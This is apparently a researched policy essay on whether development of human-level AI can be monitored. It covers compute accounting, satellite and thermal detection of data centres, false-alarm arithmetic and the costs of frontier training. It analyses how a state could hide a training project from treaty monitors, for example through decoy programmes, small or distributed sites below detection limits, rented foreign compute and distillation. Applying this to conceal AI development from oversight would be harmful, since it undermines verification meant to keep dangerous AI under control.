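# Can the development of human-level AI be monitored, and which actors can be watched?

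## What monitoring AI development means and what could be observed

Monitoring AI development means collecting information, with or without the developers' consent, about who is building advanced AI, what resources they have and how far they have got. States have monitored one another's nuclear and chemical weapons programs for decades, through spying and through treaties that let inspectors visit declared sites. No treaty gives inspectors comparable access to AI development. Interest in creating one comes mostly from the prospect of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled people.

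Monitoring AI development has recently become a practical policy question. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies (companies that train some of the most capable models of the day) signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination. They claimed that the companies are close to fully automating that research. IFP, an American think tank, describes the letter and recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. If the two countries agreed to slow down, each would want to check that the other had done so.

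### The early form of the question

Carl Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, compared arms control for software with arms control for nuclear weapons. The software he considered would be at least as capable as skilled humans and might design its own successors too quickly for people to deliberate or supervise. Several writers had called for regulation to slow the field down. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some of them pointed to the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. Shulman wanted to work out how far that analogy holds.

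AI development is harder to detect than nuclear weapons development because its inputs are less distinctive. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote that nuclear weapons need rare radioactive materials, large specialised equipment and other things an outsider can recognise, while AI research can proceed with only skilled researchers and computing hardware. They concluded that verifying an agreement would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" across the whole territory of every participating state.

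McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that even within a single state it would be very difficult to prevent individuals from researching AI. A participant in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a discussion thread on the web forum LessWrong, worried about governments secretly developing something that "may (eventually) require nothing beyond a few programmers in a few rooms". In the same thread, James Miller posted scenarios from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president has little hope of penetrating a Chinese programme because it consists of only twenty software engineers. He considers proposing that each country monitor the other's programme, but drops the idea because each would build a fake programme for the other to watch and secretly continue the real one. In another, American spies find the Chinese project because it is large enough to detect.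 The scenarios are fictional, but they show that the disagreement is mostly about how large an AI project has to be.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a near-synonym for human-level machine intelligence), Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) leaned towards expecting AGI projects to be large. They acknowledged that some writers thought AI much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons, but replied that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. According to *Regulation and AI Risk*, by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, the legal scholar Matthew Scherer similarly argued in 2015 that the growing role of governments and large corporations in AI research could make the field easier to regulate.

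Sotala and Yampolskiy credit Shulman with two suggestions for making monitoring more feasible. The first is that narrow AI systems and early general ones could analyse data from mass surveillance and wiretapping to help establish that nobody was building something more advanced. The second is that machine inspectors could have unlimited access to a state's secrets but be able to communicate only treaty violations. A participant in the LessWrong thread adds lie detection, but doubts that governments would tolerate it. All of these remedies require extensive access, or technology that a state would have to trust before letting it in.

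### Why nobody outside can see the moment

Writers share a rough idea of human-level machine intelligence but disagree about where the line falls. McGinnis describes "strong AI" as machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. Shulman and Armstrong set a much more demanding standard, requiring programs that can substitute for people in almost every field, including AI research. Sotala and Yampolskiy require performance at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including novel ones, and admit that they treat the boundary as sharp only for simplicity. They also cite Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who argued that no clear division separates narrow AI from AGI and that attempts to establish criteria have failed. Two monitors using different definitions could therefore honestly reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

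Even if observers agreed on one definition of human-level AI, they would have trouble telling when a system met it, because capability is a property of software. A trained model is a very large file of numbers. During training, chips adjust those numbers, doing much the same arithmetic at much the same power whether the resulting model is brilliant or mediocre. To find out how capable the model is, someone has to give it tasks and score its answers. The model's owner holds the file, picks the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out its best performance, and decides whether to share the results. Abilities also arrive unevenly, so there may be no particular day when the system becomes human-level, even for the people running the tests.

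*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warns that many properties of frontier models are difficult even for their developers to verify directly. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, cannot yet reliably establish how a model works internally to another party's satisfaction.

Dangerous AI is harder to identify than chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, as AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University, points out, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. AI inspectors therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than check whether a substance is present. People qualified to make that judgement are expensive. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by the same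 account, against perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for a senior engineer working on frontier AI. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes a treaty with an international body to monitor development and ban large-scale training, and he also identifies telling benign AI from dangerous AI as a particular difficulty.

An outsider therefore has to work from indirect evidence. An organisation's resources, staff and published results can show that it is in a position to build a human-level system, but not that it has built one.

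### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are often confused, but they are different activities. Monitoring is the collection of information about what an actor is doing. Verification is the use of that information to judge whether the actor is keeping a rule or has made a true declaration. Enforcement is whatever other parties then do about a violation. For example, photographing a new data centre by satellite is monitoring, and checking whether the building breaks an agreed limit is verification. If it does, sanctions or sabotage would count as enforcement.

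The United States assesses monitoring and verification separately, according to a writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). When the president submits a treaty to the Senate, the package must include a formal verification assessment, which an assistant secretary prepares and the Secretary of State signs. The intelligence community produces its own monitoring assessment. The separation is sensible because a judgement about compliance depends on the wording of the rule and how much doubt a government can accept, as well as on satellite evidence. The writer also warns that weak verification can be worse than none, because a state that wrongly believes a threat has gone will not develop other ways to reduce it, and a state that expects to escape detection has a reason to cheat.

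Monitoring matters even without a treaty. One proposal for keeping the peace, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on each state's threat to sabotage a rival that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. To act on a threat to strike at a certain point, a state must know when its rival has reached that point. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the scheme depends on states observing one another's progress, and that doing so reliably is harder than its proponents acknowledge.

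The other two jobs must also be done early enough for enforcement to work. Shulman and Armstrong argue that other states can punish a breach of a nuclear agreement after the fact, whereas a covert intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand later sanctions. If they are right, discovering the project a year late would be useless. The argument assumes a very fast jump in power, which many people doubt. If progress were slower, a late discovery would still be useful.

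Each of these arrangements has a drawback for the watched party. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), a study of emerging technology and arms control, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which information that proves compliance may also expose vulnerabilities, sometimes so seriously that the harm outweighs the benefit of the deal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects the same problem with AI, since even basic facts such as a computing site's location or capacity could reveal other sensitive information.

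### What goes into AI, and how to measure it

Developers need computing capacity ("compute"), skilled people, algorithms and data. Compute is physical, since chips sit in buildings, draw electricity and give off heat. People are physical too, with homes and employers, but what matters about them is what they know. Algorithms and data are information, so anyone who has them can copy them almost for free and send the copies abroad within hours, leaving the originals in place.

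This is why most proposals for monitoring begin with compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that compute is necessary for frontier AI, is detectable at large scale, and can be withheld and counted, and that few companies make or own much of it. The board estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. It also thinks that outsiders could verify, today or in the near future, how much compute there is, where it is, and how it is divided between training (building a model) and inference (running a finished one).

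Discussions of AI monitoring often use three units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Analysts use it to add up the capacity of different chips, but the total is imperfect because chips with the same arithmetic speed can differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data. Megawatts measure the electrical power a site draws.

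For example, a data centre might have 100,000 H100s, each able to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so this example assumes that they achieve 40% of that speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds.

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

Each H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so the site draws roughly 130 megawatts. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so an analyst who knows only a site's power supply has to guess which chips it uses before calculating the FLOP.

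A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which some rule applies, such as a duty to report. By the same arithmetic, this data centre would cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so an inspector who came every three months could miss the entire run. A company with 1,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to cross it.

Writers of the early 2010s often compared computers with brains, and their comparisons give a rough idea of how much hardware a few programmers in a few rooms would need. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote two estimates of the brain's computing capacity, 10^14 operations per second from Hans Moravec and 10^17 from Nick Bostrom, but caution that no reliable conversion exists between such operations and FLOP. If the two are treated as roughly equivalent, between a fraction of one H100 and about a hundred H100s would match a brain. A hundred H100s draw about 130 kilowatts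 and would fit in a room. On this view, only the right software was missing, and twenty clever engineers might write it anywhere.

This picture leaves out training. A hundred H100s would need a thousand years to perform the computation that the large data centre performs in one. Nobody knows how much training a human-level system requires, but if it takes around 10^27 FLOP, the small secret project has too few chips to succeed, however good its engineers are. The project becomes feasible if someone finds a way to train with a thousandth of the compute, or if the group obtains a model that somebody else has already trained, because then it needs only enough chips for inference. Monitoring compute assumes that neither will happen soon, or at least not unnoticed.

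### The three tasks of a monitor

A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal writes that one question planners should ask at the outset is whether the prohibited items are big, unmovable and hard to hide, or small, mobile and easy to hide. AI hardware fits both descriptions. A working data centre with 100,000 chips is impractical to move, but the chips are shipped in boxes before they are installed. A monitor therefore has three tasks.

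One task for a monitor is to watch the facilities it already knows about, checking how many chips each holds, who uses them, and whether they are doing what the operator declares. A facility's location and size are easy to establish, but it is much harder to tell what its chips are computing, because training and heavy inference can look alike from outside.

Another is to follow new chips from the factory to wherever they end up. The stock keeps growing and operators keep replacing old hardware, so even a perfect inventory taken today would be badly out of date within a couple of years. Monitors would also need to know who rents the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a developer can get around controls based on location or shipments by renting capacity in another jurisdiction, since no hardware has to move.

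The last is to find hidden capacity, meaning chips that are missing from the accounts or were in circulation before anyone started counting. Small errors matter a great deal. If the world held ten million H100-equivalents and a monitor could locate 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 100,000, as many as in the data centre in the example above. Miller's decoy would rely on these missing chips to train the real model elsewhere while a declared programme passed every inspection.

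## Why sensors and satellites do not reveal advanced AI development

Environmental monitoring detects an activity from outside by its physical traces. It has worked for decades against nuclear weapons programmes, often without the watched country's consent. It suits nuclear work because the traces come directly from the activity that treaties restrict, but AI development leaves no equivalent traces.

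### How nuclear monitoring works

Splitting atoms produces substances that hardly anything else produces. In September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filter papers. Chemists identified these fission products in the dust, and the United States concluded that the Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, without needing to enter the country or know where the test site was.

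Underground nuclear tests release much less radioactive material, but xenon gas can seep out through cracks in the rock. Some radioactive forms of xenon produced by fission last only days, so detecting them means the fission was recent. A station in northern Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test in 2006. But reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, and the international monitoring network detected none from North Korea's 2009 test.

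Underground explosions also produce seismic waves. The mixture of waves usually differs from an earthquake's because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. With readings from several stations, analysts can estimate an explosion's location, time and size.

Enrichment plants raise the proportion of uranium-235 in uranium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency wipe surfaces at these plants with cotton cloths and send them to laboratories, which can measure the proportion in a single particle too small to see. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5%, and weapons material usually about 90%. If an operator declares 4% and a particle contains 60%, somebody has enriched uranium far beyond the declared level, either at the plant or wherever its equipment came from.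 When inspectors found highly enriched particles at Iran's Natanz plant in 2003, Iran blamed imported equipment. The agency later judged that the evidence tended to support this explanation for most of the particles.

In all of these methods, the trace comes from the restricted act. A test ban forbids explosions, which produce the xenon and the tremor. A limit on enrichment forbids highly enriched uranium, and the particle on the cloth is a piece of that uranium. The trace may be hard to find, but finding it nearly proves that the act took place.

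Even so, doubt about seismic detection once shaped a treaty. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections to police a ban on all nuclear tests. An inspection could settle a doubtful case, but it would also give the visitors a chance to spy. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismological calculations. The talks, which also stuck on other points, failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that followed later that year left out underground tests.

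### What shows on the outside of a data centre

Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, which gives off little except heat. To check compliance with a treaty limit on training compute, an outside monitor would therefore have to look for what a large number of chips needs, such as a building, a power supply and a cooling system.

Construction is the easiest of these to follow. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten metres, are detailed enough to show cleared land and new roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a planned 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations.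 Khazna had also said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later said an "initial project phase" would end in December 2026.

The cooling equipment at a finished site gives a rough idea of how much power the site uses. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* describes how analysts identify them. They look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then count and measure the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

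Epoch AI expects 80% of its data centre power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some errors are larger. When its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

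Good images can also show whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. In March 2026, water vapour over some of Building 1's cooling towers suggested that the building was operating. Building 4 had no vapour and still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4 looked operational too, because images showed cars outside and coloured smears on some of its fans. The smears appear because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and the turning blades move in between.

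A wrong guess about which chips a site contains can distort an estimate of its computing capacity. Epoch AI lists Horinger at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, at 946 megawatts and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An analyst who confused the two kinds of hardware would misjudge a site's capacity by a factor of about two and a half, even with a perfect reading of its power. Epoch AI usually infers the chips from what it knows about the owner's purchases.

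Thermal cameras measure the heat directly. The London company SatVu sells heat images from satellites, and its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises them as proof that a site has started operating, often days or weeks before any public announcement. DataCentreNews UK gives the resolution as 3.5 metres, by day and night. One of SatVu's images shows a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company released the image to show investors what it could do for them.

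### Why capacity does not reveal use

On a thermal camera, cryptocurrency mines and data centres both appear as buildings that give off a lot of heat. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather also needs a substation and a lot of cooling. According to War on the Rocks, a single cluster of AI chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Its owner can switch between these uses without moving anything a satellite could photograph.

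Outsiders know about the use of chips at two sites in Inner Mongolia only from what people have said. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre there. People familiar with the plan say that the chips are for inference and that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. If DeepSeek did begin a training run, the building would look the same from above. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes the other site, which has 221 megawatts and about 123,000 H100-equivalents. Its operator, VNET, says that the campus handles training-related requests. The chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

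Training and inference draw power differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips pause together to exchange results, so the power draw can rise and fall within seconds. An instrument on the site's power supply could record this, but a satellite that passes overhead a few times a day could not. Even the instrument might not be enough to identify training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that it is probably difficult to classify a chip's work from its power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the monitor.

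Overhead images are much better at catching violations when the rule concerns something visible. The Federation of American Scientists describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, received permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis. In April 2025, photographs from a plane showed 35. Residents complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. As in nuclear monitoring, this worked because the photographs showed the restricted objects themselves. A limit on AI training can't be enforced from the air in the same way.

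### How small a site can be before it disappears

A monitor who could find every large cluster would at least know where to send inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how the chance of finding a hidden site changes with its size. It concludes that detecting hidden capacity is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, because the other parts deal with chips the monitor already knows about. The table uses the paper's rounded figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

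| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Ordinary sites that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of cooling equipment | The largest cryptocurrency mines and industrial plants |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
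| 100 | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial premises |

The biggest drop in a site's visibility comes between 10,000 chips and 1,000. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, so they are mostly found on large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, against 3% of smaller buildings. A 10,000-chip site fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a large array of towers beside it looks odd. A 1,000-chip site would normally use the kind of chiller found on hospital roofs, which does not look unusual.

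Electricity records are similarly ambiguous. Steady power use through the night distinguishes data centres from offices, but not from smelters, cold stores, telephone exchanges or cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. The monitor also needs the electricity company's cooperation, which a hostile state is unlikely to allow.

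Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that more exotic sensors would help much. The distinctive data traffic of a training run travels between chips on an internal network, so an eavesdropper outside would learn little. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, but only from nearby, so they cannot be used to search a country, though they can help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, including an underground one.

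The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes largely from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. The classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. A perfect score on a small sample is similarly weak evidence, since a classifier that found 20 large sites out of 20 could still plausibly have a true miss rate as high as 14%. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

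A site at this limit of detection, with 10,000 H100s, could finish a large training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. This assumes the same chip speed as for the 100,000-chip data centre discussed earlier, which gives the site a total of 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

If the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI believes most frontier developers do, an H100 is about twice as fast and the run takes about 15 days. Analysts can still find debris from a nuclear test weeks later, but a training run leaves nothing outdoors, so a monitor who finds the building in the second month cannot tell from outside whether the run took place.

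How much satellites can help enforce a treaty depends on where it sets its limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A 10,000-chip site would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so satellites could help a lot in enforcing the highest limits. But a 1,000-chip site could reach the lowest limit in 29 days, and a single container with 100 chips could reach it in under ten months.

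### How much of the world's AI compute is on the map

Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers gives some idea of how much AI compute a determined group of outsiders can locate. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the catalogue with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered by then, a share Epoch AI put at about 15%. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the catalogue covered 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

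These percentages are weak evidence of how well satellites find hidden sites. Epoch AI's analysts mostly learn of a data centre from news reports, company announcements, other databases and social media, then use satellite images to pin down its location and measure its equipment. The Federation of American Scientists similarly considers ordinary satellite photographs poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Most operators in the catalogue were happy for people to know that they were building something, but a state would not announce a secret project. The missing half may not be secret, since the catalogue concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI warns, however, that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

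### Why searching everywhere produces false alarms

A monitor looking for one secret site has to check a very large number of ordinary ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If a monitor has a list of 20,000 candidate buildings and only one is the target, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 200 false alarms. The 1% rate is an assumption, and an optimistic one for small sites.

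19,999 × 0.01 ≈ 200 false alarms

Even if the classifier always flags the real site, the monitor ends up with about 201 flagged buildings, each with about a 0.5% chance of being the real site. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000 for a flagged building to have an even chance of being the real site.

Inspectors would then have to investigate the suspected sites. At the rate of seven inspections a year that the United States wanted in 1963, 200 visits would take almost 29 years. States might agree to more visits for AI, but inspectors would be entering data centres where companies and armed forces keep some of their most valuable secrets.

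Checking electricity records as well would help. If they also had a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors were independent of the classifier's, only about two innocent buildings would fail both tests. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, but that seems too optimistic for the buildings that matter most. A cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary commercial data centre has heavy cooling and a steady power draw for the same reason, so it is likely to fail both tests. Tips from informants do not share this weakness and could shorten the list before anyone looks at an image.

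### The military complex near Beijing

Beijing Military City, a complex under construction south-west of the Chinese capital, shows how hard it can be to judge a single suspicious site. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests that it could hide a data centre for a secret AGI programme. He cites Financial Times reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Its military purpose would explain heavy security, the site has room to expand, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

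Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, in a review he describes as preliminary and non-specialist. He thinks the complex is probably a hardened command centre but may have other roles. He adds that a government running a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence.

Digging, guards and a lot of land should barely raise our confidence that a site is a secret data centre, because a large underground command centre would involve them too. Evidence should raise that confidence only if it is more likely when there is a secret data centre than when there isn't. The absence of visible computing equipment should count against the data centre theory, at least a little. If analysts explain that absence away as concealment, no photograph can count against the theory.

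Evidence such as new power lines and substations far larger than a command centre needs would be more informative. The heat from a very large site would also be hard to hide in the lake. If no heat escaped, 100 megawatts would warm a million cubic metres of water by about two degrees Celsius a day, and a gigawatt by about twenty. In practice, much of the heat would escape from the surface, where a thermal camera could detect it. The public evidence gives an intelligence agency reason to keep watching the complex, but it is too weak to support accusing China of anything.

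### What satellites can still do

An optimist about satellites could object that it hardly matters if sites with 10,000 chips escape notice, because nobody will build human-level AI with so few. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest training run in late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 250 times the capacity of a site at the edge of satellite detection. Epoch AI argues that the massive chillers such sites need are hard to hide.

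This is a good reply as long as the frontier remains that expensive. It also relies on what satellite images show best, which is construction. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked for its 2025 launch, it took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power. A government that notices the cleared land therefore has a year or more to find out who is building the site and why. It can also compare its own capacity with a rival's without asking permission. Epoch AI, a private organisation, estimated that Huawei's Horinger site has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

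Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter for sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, then confirming the findings with other methods. This seems right, because satellites can narrow the search and make a secret gigawatt project very risky to attempt, though they can't show what any site is computing.

Koopmanschap and Barten set their size limits on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

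A developer might also avoid building a large site. Webster assumes that a secret project would want one huge campus, because chips that are far apart lose time exchanging data. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training, in which separate data centres work on the same model, to make this less of an obstacle. They give the example of sites with 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and each would draw about 5 megawatts, which is below the size that Clymer's classifier could reliably find. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips than rely on detecting secret data centres.

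## How many actors can build advanced AI, and whether the number is shrinking

AI development would be much easier to monitor if only a handful of organisations could build human-level AI. Their number may shrink because each generation of models costs more to train than the last, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. But any given level of ability also gets cheaper to reach every year, which should let more organisations reach it.

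Both arguments can be right, because they are about different groups. The frontier pool is everyone who can train the most capable model of the day. The follower pool is everyone who can reach some fixed level of capability, even if years after someone else. Human-level AI is roughly a fixed level, so the frontier pool matters for guessing who will build it first, and the follower pool for guessing who else will have it afterwards.

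### Early attempts to count projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every AGI project in the world. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active projects in 37 countries, barely more than in 2017. The institute's 2017 survey had found only 45 projects in 30 countries, but the 2020 survey searched more widely and corrected the 2017 figures to 70 projects in 36 countries.

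Most of the projects were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. A monitor who watched only these four would have covered two of today's leading developers and two projects that never came near the frontier, and would have missed Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

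Fitzgerald and colleagues used only public information and searched mainly in English, so they treat their count of 72 projects as a lower bound. They also found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, so a stated aim is a poor guide to which projects matter. Their suggestion that policymakers might concentrate on the larger projects is still sound, although compute is now a better measure of size than number of staff.

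### The rising price of the frontier

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated what developers pay for a final training run. The estimate spreads the price of the chips, servers and networking over their working life, charges each run for its share, and adds the electricity. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra about $30 million. Among models that were in the top ten for compute at release, the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

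Costs seem to have grown slightly more slowly since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI data showing that the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. The compute used in these runs has grown faster than their cost, partly because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if that growth continued until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's.

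A newcomer would need far more money than one training run costs. Epoch AI points out that companies also use compute to run experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. According to headlines in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money went on serving customers, but a rival would have to find customers too.

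The supply of chips might also limit how many actors can train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues and the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the number of such runs that a year's new chips could support would halve annually. This can't continue indefinitely, because eventually one run would need every chip in the world. Before then, training runs would have to grow more slowly or the chip supply would have to grow faster.

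Nobody keeps an official list of frontier developers, but most lists would include five American companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance train strong models with much less compute. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of computing capacity for just five of the world's top developers, a manageable number to watch.

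The group of companies at the frontier is small and very expensive to join, but it is less clear that it is shrinking. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the companies behind them, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were probably only months apart. Training costs had grown enormously by then, but investment and revenue had grown too, so the leading companies could keep up.

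### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, such as better model designs, data and training procedures. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main training phase, in which a language model learns from a huge quantity of text.

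In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues got a higher figure from a simple model:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The paper estimates k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, which gives an average of 0.168. It also finds that b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. That rise lets a developer hold capability constant while the natural logarithm of compute falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77 a year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute required for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

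The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because k is hard to measure. The researchers had only three families of models from which to estimate k. LLaMA 2 implies about fourfold progress a year, and LLaMA 3.1 about twentyfold. The researchers are suspicious of the higher figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability is falling. The institute is an American organisation whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For each level of capability, the author identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate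 the rate of decline. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The author forecast a reduction of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The figure of 60 may be too high. Newer models may do well on tests partly because their developers trained them with those tests in mind. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model then seems to need little compute because the larger model's training compute isn't counted. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this kind of reason. But a monitor worried about followers should still consider distillation, because it could let a small group copy most of a leader's abilities with little compute, whether or not that counts as algorithmic progress.

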